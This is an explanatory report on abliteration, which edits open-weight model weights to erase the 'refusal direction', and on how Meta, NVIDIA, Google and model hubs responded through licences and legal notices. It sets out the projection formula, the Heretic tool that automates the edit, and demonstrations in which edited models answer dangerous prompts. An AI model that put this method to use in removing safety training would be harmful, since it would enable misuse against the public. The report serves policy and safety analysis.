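# How open-weight developers and model hubs responded to abliterated models

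## What abliterated models are and how many are shared

An abliterated model is a copy of a language model whose weights someone has edited so that it rarely refuses a request. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Refusal depends largely on one identifiable pattern in a model's internal activity, and abliteration edits the weights so that this pattern can no longer arise. Researchers published the method in 2024. By 2026, people had uploaded thousands of abliterated models, mostly to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models.

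### Open weights, refusals and licences

Abliterating a model requires its weights, so outsiders cannot do it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines closed models like these as ones people can reach only through the developer's own interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all released open-weight models. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection, and its developer cannot see what people ask it, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American radio network NPR carried by the local station WYSU.

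Developers train both closed and open-weight models to refuse some requests. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. Trained models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain that the models refuse innocent ones. A company that runs a closed model can also filter inputs and outputs and suspend accounts. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides whether to use filters. Only what the developer put into the weights, including the tendency to refuse, reliably comes with the download.

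An open-weight release also comes with a licence. Some licences allow nearly any use, while others include an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds whoever accepts the licence. A developer can add gating, which requires users to log in, accept conditions or obtain approval before they download the model. These controls are legal and administrative, so they do not physically stop someone who has the file from editing it. A model made by modifying or repackaging another developer's model is called a derivative. People share derivatives on model hubs, platforms such as Hugging Face and Ollama that store and distribute users' uploads. Large models need expensive hardware, so other users often upload repackaged copies, compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers.

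### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. This list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. By 2024, researchers had found that some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features, such as a text's sentiment or language. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing.

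They gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations over each set. Call the harmful average μ and the harmless average ν. The difference between them points from "harmless" towards "harmful", and dividing it by its own length gives a vector of length one:

r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

Every layer has a difference of this kind, but most are of little use. For each model, the researchers kept the vector that best controlled refusal while disturbing other behaviour least, and this is the refusal direction.

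A difference in averages might only correlate with refusal, so the researchers tested whether changing it changed the models' behavior. When they erased the direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added the direction while the model read harmless instructions, it began to refuse those. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The pattern held in all 13 chat models they tried, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

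Erasing a direction while a model runs requires special software. The same paper showed that a permanent change to the weights has an identical effect. Many of a model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns an input x into an output Wx that joins the activations. The edit replaces each such matrix W with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The term rrᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part. Because r has length one, rᵀr = 1, and so rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. Whatever the input, the new matrix writes nothing along the refusal direction. In a toy space of two dimensions with r along the first axis, an output of (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). Everything at right angles to r survives, which is why the model can still write code or translate. Nor does the edit add any knowledge: an abliterated model can give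 away only what the original had learned.

On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited version of Alibaba's Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79%, against 7% for the original. The result for the edited version of Meta's Llama-2 7B depended on its system prompt, a block of standing instructions. It gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests with the default prompt, which told it to avoid harmful content, and to 80% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspected that the edited model no longer tended to refuse on its own but still followed instructions, including an instruction to be careful. The person running an open-weight model writes its system prompt, so such an instruction offers little protection.

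People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. In 2023, Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which was trained on data with the refusals removed. Abliteration needs no such training and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5. They thought this made removing refusals only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning was already available. Their judgement was about the models of 2024, and they added that more capable ones could soon make the risk significant.

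### From a tutorial to an automatic tool

Abliteration was in use before the paper's first version, dated 17 June 2024. Four days earlier, Labonne (2024) had published a tutorial on Hugging Face, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. It drew on a blog post in which the paper's researchers had announced the finding. Labonne credited a developer with the username FailSpy, who had turned the researchers' code into a reusable library and was already publishing a collection of abliterated models. Following the tutorial still took some skill, since the reader had to run code and compare the results by eye.

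Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, removed most of that work. Its developers describe it as combining an advanced form of the 2024 method with an optimiser, which searches for good settings automatically. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, sees AI models as tools like search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what the models may say. According to the NPR report on WYSU, a user types two lines of instructions and may have a result within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist and that a $400 laptop is now enough.

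Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reported that Alice also ran Heretic on six models and gave each one 110 dangerous prompts, on subjects from phishing to chemical weapons. The abliterated versions complied with 96 to 100% of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to refusing none, and Orr inferred that the strength of a model's safety training makes no difference to how well it withstands abliteration. Six models are weak evidence for such a general claim, and Alice sells safety services. The test also measured only whether a model answered, not whether its instructions for a weapon would work. The results are still evidence that Heretic removes refusals, and they fit the earlier research well. By April 2026, Heretic had 17,800 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them added since February.

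### What abliteration costs in quality

Measurements show that abliteration leaves most of a model's abilities intact, with modest losses in particular areas. Arditi and colleagues compared original and edited models on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. For the largest model in each of their five families, no score changed by more than 1.5 points in either direction. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the popular answer is false, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Labonne's edited 8-billion-parameter model dropped on every benchmark, but a further round of training recovered most of the loss, except in mathematics.

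Those figures come from people who did the editing themselves. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a model that the public was using. The model, an abliterated Qwen3.5-27B from Huihui AI, a prolific publisher of such models, had about 216,000 downloads. It scored 0.66 points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, a difference that may be noise. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 5.75 points under one scoring method and 6.87 under another.

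Huihui AI calls its own method crude, and the post's author wrongly guessed that about three quarters of the loss came from poor workmanship. In a follow-up, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, the author abliterated the same model with the more careful 2024 method and found that about 88% of the TruthfulQA loss remained on the second way of scoring. The careful method did remove refusals more thoroughly. The original model refused 35 of 39 test prompts, Huihui AI's version refused 7, and the careful version refused none.

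It is unclear why abliteration lowers TruthfulQA scores. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a model trained to be cautious tends to hold back, so the refusal direction may carry some of the caution that helps a model reject popular falsehoods. The edit may also make a model more agreeable in general. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared models before and after the edit using 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, and found that abliteration changed how they decided, which has no obvious link to refusing. An abliterated model therefore differs from the original in more than its refusals, but it is close enough for most purposes, and users seem to accept the difference, judging by the downloads.

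### Why the counts differ

An NPR report on WYSU in May 2026 put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Other published figures run to more than twice that, and the largest comes from an online catalogue that tries to list every abliterated model as it appears. Another comes from NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US Congress that September. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, used a count based on tags, the labels attached to a model's page. Three research papers measured the wider supply of models with weakened safeguards: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

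| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WYSU (NPR) | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| August 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Uncensored models, found by tracing links between models | Over 11,000 |
| October 2025 | Sokhansanj | Repositories of modified models | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | WYSU (NPR) | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
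| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |
| September 2026 | NCITE | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |
| September 2026 | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Repositories linked to the removal of safeguards | 12,360 |
| Updated hourly | Online catalogue | Abliterated models, including repackaged copies | Over 15,000 |

The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. An uncensored model is any model altered to refuse less, whether by abliteration, fine-tuning or merging, which blends the weights of several models into one. Every abliterated model is therefore uncensored, but Hartford's 2023 model was uncensored without being abliterated. NCITE can therefore say that no abliterated model existed in 2023, although uncensored ones were already in circulation. The two papers from 2025 both cover the wider category, so their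 totals cannot be compared with NPR's later figure to measure growth.

The unit being counted matters at least as much. Hugging Face stores models in repositories, which are roughly folders with a page attached, and most counts are of repositories. If one person abliterates a model and five others each upload a compressed version of the result, there are six repositories, even though the model was abliterated only once. The catalogue deliberately includes such copies, which largely explains why its total is more than double NPR's. In the September 2026 study, only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories held original uncensored models.

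Counting by tag misses abliterated models that nobody labelled and includes some that people altered by other means. A few discrepancies also have no clear explanation. NCITE described its figure of 5,000 as steadily rising, yet it is lower than the one NPR broadcast three months earlier. Neither gave a search method, so a different search or an older count could explain the gap. NPR also cited NCITE's research when it said that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those uncensored by other methods. That is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 figure of 11,000 uncensored models, unless the two sets of researchers treated merges and repackaged copies differently.

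The growth in abliterated models is better established than any single total. NPR's two figures imply a tenfold rise in about two years. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied the roughly 2 million models of all kinds that Hugging Face held in August 2025, and 6,000 would be only 0.3% of them. These counts don't measure how much people use abliterated models, because one popular copy can matter more than a thousand unused ones. Download counts are also an imperfect measure, since the same person may download a model many times.

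### Three possible responses

A developer can forbid abliterated copies of its model in the licence, and a hub can refuse to host them. These measures make the copies harder to find and expose those who publish them to some legal risk. But the original weights remain public, and anyone who has them can repeat the edit for a few dollars.

The developer can instead try to add a tamper-resistant safeguard before release, which is a safety measure meant to keep working after someone alters the weights. For example, the developer could spread refusal over many directions or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Such safeguards are hard to build because the attacker has every parameter, can experiment in private for as long as they like, and needs to succeed only once before sharing the result.

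A developer can also accept that copies without refusals will exist and release the model anyway. The decision to publish then depends on what the model could do for a malicious user once its refusals are gone. The developer should find that out before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

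## Meta's Llama licence and its legal notice to the Heretic project

Meta publishes its open-weight Llama models under its own licences. The terms for Llama 3, released in April 2024, forbade many harmful uses but not the removal of safety measures. Meta banned such removal in September 2024, with Llama 3.2. In May 2026 a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which then withdrew its altered Llama models.

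### How the terms changed from Llama 3 to Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. Anyone who publishes a modified version must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". They must also follow an acceptable use policy, which is part of the agreement.

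The policy and the model's refusals serve much the same purpose. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) noted that many developers train models on human feedback partly to make them less likely to produce what their policies forbid. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta listed the risks it wanted this training to reduce, such as terrorism, human trafficking and self-harm, and the list closely matches the uses forbidden by that model's licence. Abliterating a Llama model therefore removes the part of the policy that Meta was able to build into the weights.

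Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbade using the model for violence, malware, fraud and many other purposes, and required people to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system. But it had no specific rule against removing the model's refusals. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2024, has the same list of forbidden uses. Meta did change the licence itself that month, dropping a ban on using Llama to improve other language models and tightening the wording on when a derivative must carry Llama branding, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024).

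Meta banned the removal of safety measures two months later, in the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids taking any step "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to "facilitate" such a step. The same clause forbids enabling functions that Meta has disabled. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause word for word. Llama 3.3 came out between those two versions, so its policy presumably had the clause as well.

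| Model | Release | Ban on removing safety measures | Other changes to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | No | Starting point for the comparison |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | No | Use to improve other language models now allowed; tighter wording on branding |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Yes | New references to laws on biological and chemical weapons; new rule on tools designed to generate unlawful content |
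| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes | Same list of forbidden uses as Llama 3.2 |

The text of Meta's terms suggests that the ban was part of a more general tightening. Meta added it along with several other rules that have nothing to do with refusals, and its wording is broad enough to cover fine-tuning, which people were using to remove refusals in 2023. Meta's policy for Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, has an almost identical clause. That policy is undated, so it is unclear which version came first, but it suggests that Meta's lawyers were not thinking only of Llama. The dates would also fit a reaction to abliteration. Labonne's tutorial and the paper by Arditi and colleagues both appeared in June 2024, perhaps too late to influence the July terms, and the ban followed in September. However, Meta does not seem to have publicly linked the ban to abliteration.

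The drafting is also somewhat ambiguous. The policy lists things that people agree not to use Llama for, and the ban sits under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights. Read very literally, it might stop someone from using Llama to remove safety measures from something else, but not from removing Llama's own. This reading seems strained, since the clause also mentions functions that Meta itself has disabled, but a publisher could raise it in a dispute.

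### What Meta can do about a breach

If someone breaks the terms, Meta may end their licence, and they must then delete the model and stop using it. The agreement sets no fine and does not require Meta to give a warning or allow time to correct the problem. If the person carried on, Meta would have to sue, and the licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction. Licensees also agree to protect Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of Llama, whether or not they have broken the terms. A person who publishes an abliterated Llama could therefore owe Meta money if a victim of its misuse sued the company.

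On paper, people accept these terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. That would include the person who abliterates a Llama model, the person who repackages it and the person who downloads the result. The licence gives the maker of a derivative ownership of it, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. An abliterator could therefore own the edit but have no right to distribute the model that contains it.

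The licence is less useful against a tool. Heretic is a program that contains no Llama weights, so its developers need no permission from Meta to write or share it. The word "facilitate" in the ban might cover them, but only if they had accepted the licence by using Llama. Ending the licence would release them from the acceptable use policy, because the only terms that survive termination concern warranties, liability and the choice of court. A developer who deleted every Llama file could apparently go on improving a tool that other people use on Llama.

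### The notice of May 2026

By 21 May 2026, the Heretic project had announced the notice on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. According to Techyon's summary of the announcement, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the notice came from a services provider representing Meta. AI-RADAR's summary, *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, adds that it arrived by email. The project responded by removing its Llama derivatives from every model repository it controlled. Neither summary gives the number of models or the date the notice arrived.

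The project complied sarcastically. It announced that it was "recanting" and observed that Llama ranked among the 200 best language models, behind 168 others on the LM Arena leaderboard. It also pointed out that Meta faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had created Llama. Techyon took some of this at face value, reporting that the project wanted AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". AI-RADAR recognised the joke. Both relied on one side's account, and Techyon's mistake is a reason to be careful with its details, but they agree on the main events.

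The notice's allegations are much less clear. Neither summary quotes the notice or identifies a clause that Heretic allegedly broke. AI-RADAR describes an intellectual property dispute, which may be its own interpretation. The ban on removing safety measures is the obvious candidate, but it would cover only derivatives of Llama 3.2 and later models, and the project withdrew all its Llama derivatives, apparently regardless of version. Meta may have relied on copyright or on the rules about names and attribution, or the project may have found it simpler to remove everything. Meta does not appear to have explained the notice publicly.

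The known effects were narrow. The summaries describe the removal of models, not of the Heretic program, and mention no notice to any other publisher, such as Huihui AI. They refer only to repositories the project controlled, but many people have used Heretic to make and upload their own models.

At least one such model was still on offer a month later. On 21 June, Featherless AI listed *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct heretic*, with a reported 3 refusals out of 416, against 406 for the original. The two models scored almost the same on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, at 0.8025 and 0.8020. The listing does not prove that the model still ran. The model also derives from Llama 3.1, so Meta could not have used the ban from Llama 3.2 against it.

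The project began preparing for further trouble. In an undated GitHub post, Heretic's creator Weidmann, who uses the name p-e-w, wrote that the project was "under attack". The post blames authoritarian attitudes towards AI around the world and does not name Meta. It notes that nearly all of the models made with Heretic were on Hugging Face and that only Weidmann could change the main code. This concentration made the project an easy target for a legal notice. By the time of the post, the project had also placed a copy of its code on Codeberg, a German site.

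### The Financial Times test

Later that month, the Financial Times (FT) showed that the withdrawal mattered little to someone willing to make their own copy. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the FT's article from 25 May, describes how the FT used Heretic on Llama 3.3. Removing the model's refusals took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The edited model then answered questions that the original refused to answer, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin.

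The FT's test was an informal demonstration. The newspaper did not report what computer it used, how many prompts it tried or whether the answers were accurate. The test is good evidence that an ordinary user can get past Llama's refusals, but weak evidence about how much harm the modified model could do. The FT may have run it before the project took down its Llama models, but the order matters little because Heretic works on the original weights, which Meta had not withdrawn.

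Weidmann told the FT that people had used Heretic to create more than 3,500 models since its release in late 2025, and that these had 13 million downloads. A few popular models probably account for much of that total. As Heretic's creator, Weidmann has an interest in showing that it is widely used. His figures also combine Llama with other model families, so they do not show how much of this activity the notice affected.

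GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, told the newspaper that it forbids content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It does not ban source code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since such code has educational value and helps security researchers. The statement was not a ruling on Heretic, but it suggests why a complaint about the tool might have failed.

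Meta declined to comment on the FT's findings. A person close to the company said Meta assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can find sufficient safeguards. This defence does not depend on the licence. If Meta's assessments are sound, a Llama model without refusals should not pose a catastrophic risk, although it could still help with fraud or smaller-scale violence.

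### Whether Meta could enforce the licence in court

Copyright may not cover model weights in the United States, because it generally protects work created by a human author, and weights are numbers produced by an automatic process. If it does not cover them, people may not need Meta's permission to copy them, and losing the licence would then matter little to anyone who had never agreed to its terms.

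Meta has two plausible replies. It could argue that its engineers made enough creative choices, for example about the training data, for the model to count as their work. It could also rely on contract law, because people can promise not to do something with a file whether or not copyright protects it. The licence leaves room for both arguments. It grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", requires redistributors to include a notice asserting Meta's copyright, and treats use of the model as acceptance of the agreement.

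The contract argument looks fairly strong against someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website and then published an abliterated copy. It is weaker against someone who downloaded that copy and never saw the terms, because a court might not treat using a file as agreeing to a contract. Meta might also find it hard to prove a financial loss, because it distributes the model for free. It could instead ask a court to order the publisher to stop. Heretic complied, so these questions remain open.

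A more practical objection is that Meta cannot enforce the policy even if it is legally valid. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued that the policy "has no teeth", because a company cannot prevent people from misusing a model once it has released the weights. The events of May 2026 partly answer this objection, since an email was enough to make a prominent project withdraw its models, apparently without a lawsuit. A small publisher has good reason to comply even with a demand it might defeat in court, because defending a case is expensive.

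But a legal notice works only against people Meta can identify, and mostly against those who publish. Someone who runs an abliterated model at home to plan a crime is unlikely to receive a notice or obey one. Transformer's objection is therefore right about private misuse, which most of the policy covers, but too strong about public distribution.

### What one notice could achieve after two years

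When Meta sent the notice, people had been publishing abliterated models for about two years. Meta could remove some convenient copies from a well-known source, but not the ones people had already downloaded. Anyone who wanted a replacement could look for another publisher's version or make one in ten minutes. A single notice was therefore bound to do little to keep Llama models without refusals away from malicious users.

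It may have done more to influence publishers. People who share models under a known name now have a reason to avoid Llama and abliterate a model with looser terms instead. This would help Meta if it wanted to keep the Llama name off uncensored models, but it would do little for public safety, because publishers could still make similarly capable uncensored models from other families.

Acting sooner would have helped Meta only somewhat. In June 2024, when FailSpy was already publishing a collection of abliterated models, the Llama policy then in force did not ban removing safety measures. Meta had the ban from September 2024 and could have pursued publishers of Llama 3.2 derivatives when there were hundreds of abliterated models rather than thousands. But an early campaign might only have kept abliterated Llamas more obscure, and Meta would have had to search continually and send many more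 notices.

Meta has since released a model on terms that would make such a campaign harder. Fortune's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) covered the company's return to open releases in August, about three months after the notice. One of the new models, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no acceptable use policy. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to abliteration, since businesses accept standard terms more easily. But Apache 2.0 lets people modify a model and share the result without promising to preserve its refusals, so Meta cannot object to an abliterated Muse Glimmer on the ground that someone removed a safety measure.

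## How NVIDIA and Google changed licence terms on removing safeguards

Like Meta, NVIDIA and Google dropped their bans on removing safeguards when they adopted new licences. NVIDIA, the chip company that also publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, had such a ban in its licence by April 2025 but left it out of a new licence that December. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models forbid attempts to bypass safety filters, but Gemma 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no such rule. Older terms still cover some of both companies' models. NVIDIA seems to have wanted simpler terms that more developers would accept, and there is little sign that abliteration influenced the change.

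### How NVIDIA added a guardrail clause

NVIDIA introduced its Open Model License in June 2024 with the language model Nemotron-4 340B, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Nemotron family. The first version let people modify NVIDIA's models, share the results and set their own terms for their modifications. It had no clause on guardrails, the measures that keep an AI system from doing harm. It encouraged people to take reasonable steps to limit harm but prohibited only illegal uses, such as unlawful surveillance and harassment. A licence ended automatically only if its holder sued someone, claiming that the model infringed a copyright or patent. Anyone who abliterated the model and published the result would have broken no specific rule.

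NVIDIA's lawyers had probably not considered abliteration when they wrote the licence. It is dated 14 June 2024, one day after Labonne's tutorial and three days before the paper by Arditi and colleagues.

The 28 April 2025 version of NVIDIA's licence automatically ends a person's rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The same clause protects encryption, digital rights management and login mechanisms, so NVIDIA may have adapted wording that software companies use against piracy. This version also replaced the licence's short ethics section with a link to separate "Trustworthy AI" terms on NVIDIA's website.

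NVIDIA did not define "guardrail", so the clause may not cover abliteration. It mentions a guardrail's "hyperparameter", an adjustable setting, which fits a separate filter better than a habit of refusing. NVIDIA also uses the word for separate models that screen text and images. But the licence defines the model to include its learnt weights. Refusal training is a safety measure contained in those weights, and abliteration makes it less effective. The clause therefore seems more likely than not to cover abliteration, though a publisher could contest that reading.

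NVIDIA's clause was stricter than Meta's in that it ended a violator's rights automatically, whereas Meta may decide whether to end the licence. But it covered fewer people, because it applied only to the person who removed the safety measures, while Meta also forbids helping others to remove them. NVIDIA's clause would not have covered the developers of a tool like Heretic, and it might not have covered someone who downloaded a Nemotron model that another person had already abliterated.

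The clause could also apply to people who weren't trying to remove refusals. Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, and a company that did this might have lost its licence without noticing. Other companies might have good reason to replace a guardrail, such as a security firm that wants a model to analyse malware freely and uses its own filter to block requests from outside the firm.

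NVIDIA's version of 24 October 2025 allowed for such cases by ending a person's rights only if they remove a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The security firm could reasonably claim this exemption, but someone who uploads an abliterated model with no filter could not, unless they could argue that their use needs no guardrail. NVIDIA did not explain how similar the substitute must be or who decides whether it is appropriate.

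### The licences without the clause

NVIDIA's new licence for the Nemotron family is dated 15 December 2025, the day the company launched Nemotron 3 Nano. The NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License (2025) drops the older licence's guardrail clause and ethics terms. Its wording closely follows Apache 2.0, and it is irrevocable. It still ends if the licensee sues over copyright or patents, but not if they remove the model's refusals. NVIDIA also gave up its power to change the terms to comply with laws and regulations. Under the older licence, such a change could force people to accept the new terms or stop using the model.

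NVIDIA allows abliteration, but publishers of abliterated models must still protect NVIDIA against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the model, as Llama's licensees must protect Meta.

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, apparently under the older licence, and then moved it to the newer one. The Reddit user \_\_JockY\_\_ welcomed the switch in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license* and linked to the change logs for three versions of the model. Most of the post is an AI-written comparison of the two licences, which the user labelled "AI slop". Its main claim is still correct, because the guardrail clause appears only in the older licence. NVIDIA also listed Super under the newer licence in August 2026.

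NVIDIA then released a more general version of these terms, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (2026), on 2 April. It is almost identical to the Nemotron licence apart from its name, and it has no guardrail clause either. It covers Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model that also handles images, audio and video.

Less than two months later, on 28 May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, released the OpenMDW-1.1 licence and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future models in four families, including Nemotron. The licence allows people to use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* lists only two obligations under OpenMDW, to keep the licence text and to preserve copyright and attribution notices. License-review's *For Approval*, a submission of version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative,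 describes the same conditions. The duty to protect NVIDIA against claims therefore seems to have gone as well.

| Date of terms | NVIDIA's licence | If someone removes a guardrail | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Open Model License | No specific rule | Nemotron-4 340B |
| April 2025 | Open Model License, revised | Rights end automatically | Models released under the licence at that time |
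| October 2025 | Open Model License, revised again | Rights end unless the person substitutes a similar guardrail | Some Isaac GR00T, BioNeMo and Earth-2 models |
| December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | No specific rule | Nemotron 3 Nano and Super |
| April 2026 | Open Model Agreement | No specific rule | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
| May 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | No specific rule | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |

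NVIDIA first used OpenMDW for a Nemotron language model in June 2026, with Nemotron 3 Ultra, and used it again in August for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counted 48 groups of models under the licence at the end of August, 30 of them from NVIDIA. The count appeared on the licence's own blog, which has an interest in showing momentum, but it left out copies and conversions that would have inflated the total.

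### Where NVIDIA's older terms still apply

In August 2026, NVIDIA still had the October 2025 licence, with its guardrail clause, on its website. That month its table of open model families listed the Open Model License, alongside Apache 2.0, for Isaac GR00T (robotics), BioNeMo (biology and health) and Earth-2 (weather). GR00T was one of the four families that NVIDIA had promised to move to OpenMDW, but the promise covered only future releases, and earlier models do not switch automatically.

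The clause now applies mostly to models that few people would want to abliterate, such as weather models, which have no refusals to remove. It could still matter for a BioNeMo model that answers medical questions. Some older Nemotron repositories also carry the Open Model License.

Working out which terms apply to a particular model can be difficult. NVIDIA's reference page lists at least six licences across the Nemotron repositories. The repositories for Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra contain no licence file, only a link to a page elsewhere, so the terms could change without leaving a trace in the model's history. A person who downloaded a model in 2024 and followed its link a year later might have found a new guardrail clause. Whether that clause would bind them is unclear, since NVIDIA had reserved the right to change the terms only to comply with laws and regulations.

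### Google's Gemma terms and Apache 2.0

Google's Gemma Terms of Use let people distribute modified models but incorporate a Prohibited Use Policy. Young (2026) examined this policy in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* to see whether it allowed people to share abliterated models. The policy forbids using Gemma or its derivatives for "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and deliberately making a model act against the policy.

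The first of these rules is ambiguous in much the same way as NVIDIA's clause. Google's terms do not define "safety filters", and many engineers would use the phrase for a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Young concluded that, on a plain reading, removing trained refusals may break the rule. Google could also cite the second rule, because people often abliterate a model so that it will answer requests the policy prohibits. However, someone who removes refusals to study them could reply that they never made the model do anything forbidden.

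Google dropped both rules with Gemma 4. Young lists Gemma-4-31B, the model used in the study, under Apache 2.0, a licence used for ordinary software since 2004. It lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work for any purpose. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also grants rights to the relevant patents, but anyone who sues over patents in the work loses those rights.

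Abliterating a model does not breach either licence, although laws against fraud or weapons offences still apply to anyone who uses the model. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Google could not later ban abliteration for people who already have Gemma 4. It could only put stricter terms on a future model.

The older Gemma terms still apply to earlier Gemma models, and they can also apply to other companies' products built on those models. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model that screens text and images for harmful content, by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3, so both OpenMDW and the Gemma terms apply to it. NVIDIA's licence would let someone remove the model's safety training, but Google's policy might not.

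### How the Gemma policy affected one researcher

In a study, Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, used several methods to remove refusals from ten open-weight models, producing 46 altered versions. On 8 November 2026 Young checked whether each original model's licence allowed the altered versions to be shared. The next day Young made the five versions of Gemma 2 27B private because the Gemma policy might forbid their distribution.

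The other 41 stayed available, including the altered versions of Gemma 4. Most came from originals under Apache 2.0. The exception was a Mistral model whose licence allows only non-commercial research but does not mention safety behaviour. Young had a different reason for putting a login requirement on the five altered versions of OLMo 2 32B, having found no other public abliterated copy of that model. Approval is automatic, so the requirement records who downloads the models without keeping anyone out.

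The policy did little to keep an abliterated Gemma 2 27B from the public, because another Hugging Face user, byroneverson, had already published one. Young did not test how thoroughly byroneverson had removed the model's refusals. Withholding the models mainly hurt other researchers, who could no longer check the results on the exact weights that Young had tested.

The same researcher, using the same methods, withheld the altered Gemma 2 models but released the altered Gemma 4 ones, which shows that the difference between the two sets of terms can change what someone publishes. This is only one case, and a university researcher has more reason than an anonymous uploader to read a licence closely.

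Young also restored use restrictions, which Google had dropped. Apache 2.0 lets people attach further terms to their own modifications, so Young attached the restrictions from OpenRAIL++, a licence that lists forbidden uses. The altered Gemma 4 models therefore have more restrictions than Google's original, but anyone can easily avoid these restrictions by downloading the original and abliterating it themselves.

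### Whether restrictive licences were gaining ground

NVIDIA and Google might have been exceptions to a trend towards stricter licence terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Annotators recorded details such as access conditions for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. According to a graph caption in the paper, open-use licences were declining and being replaced mainly by licences with acceptable use policies.

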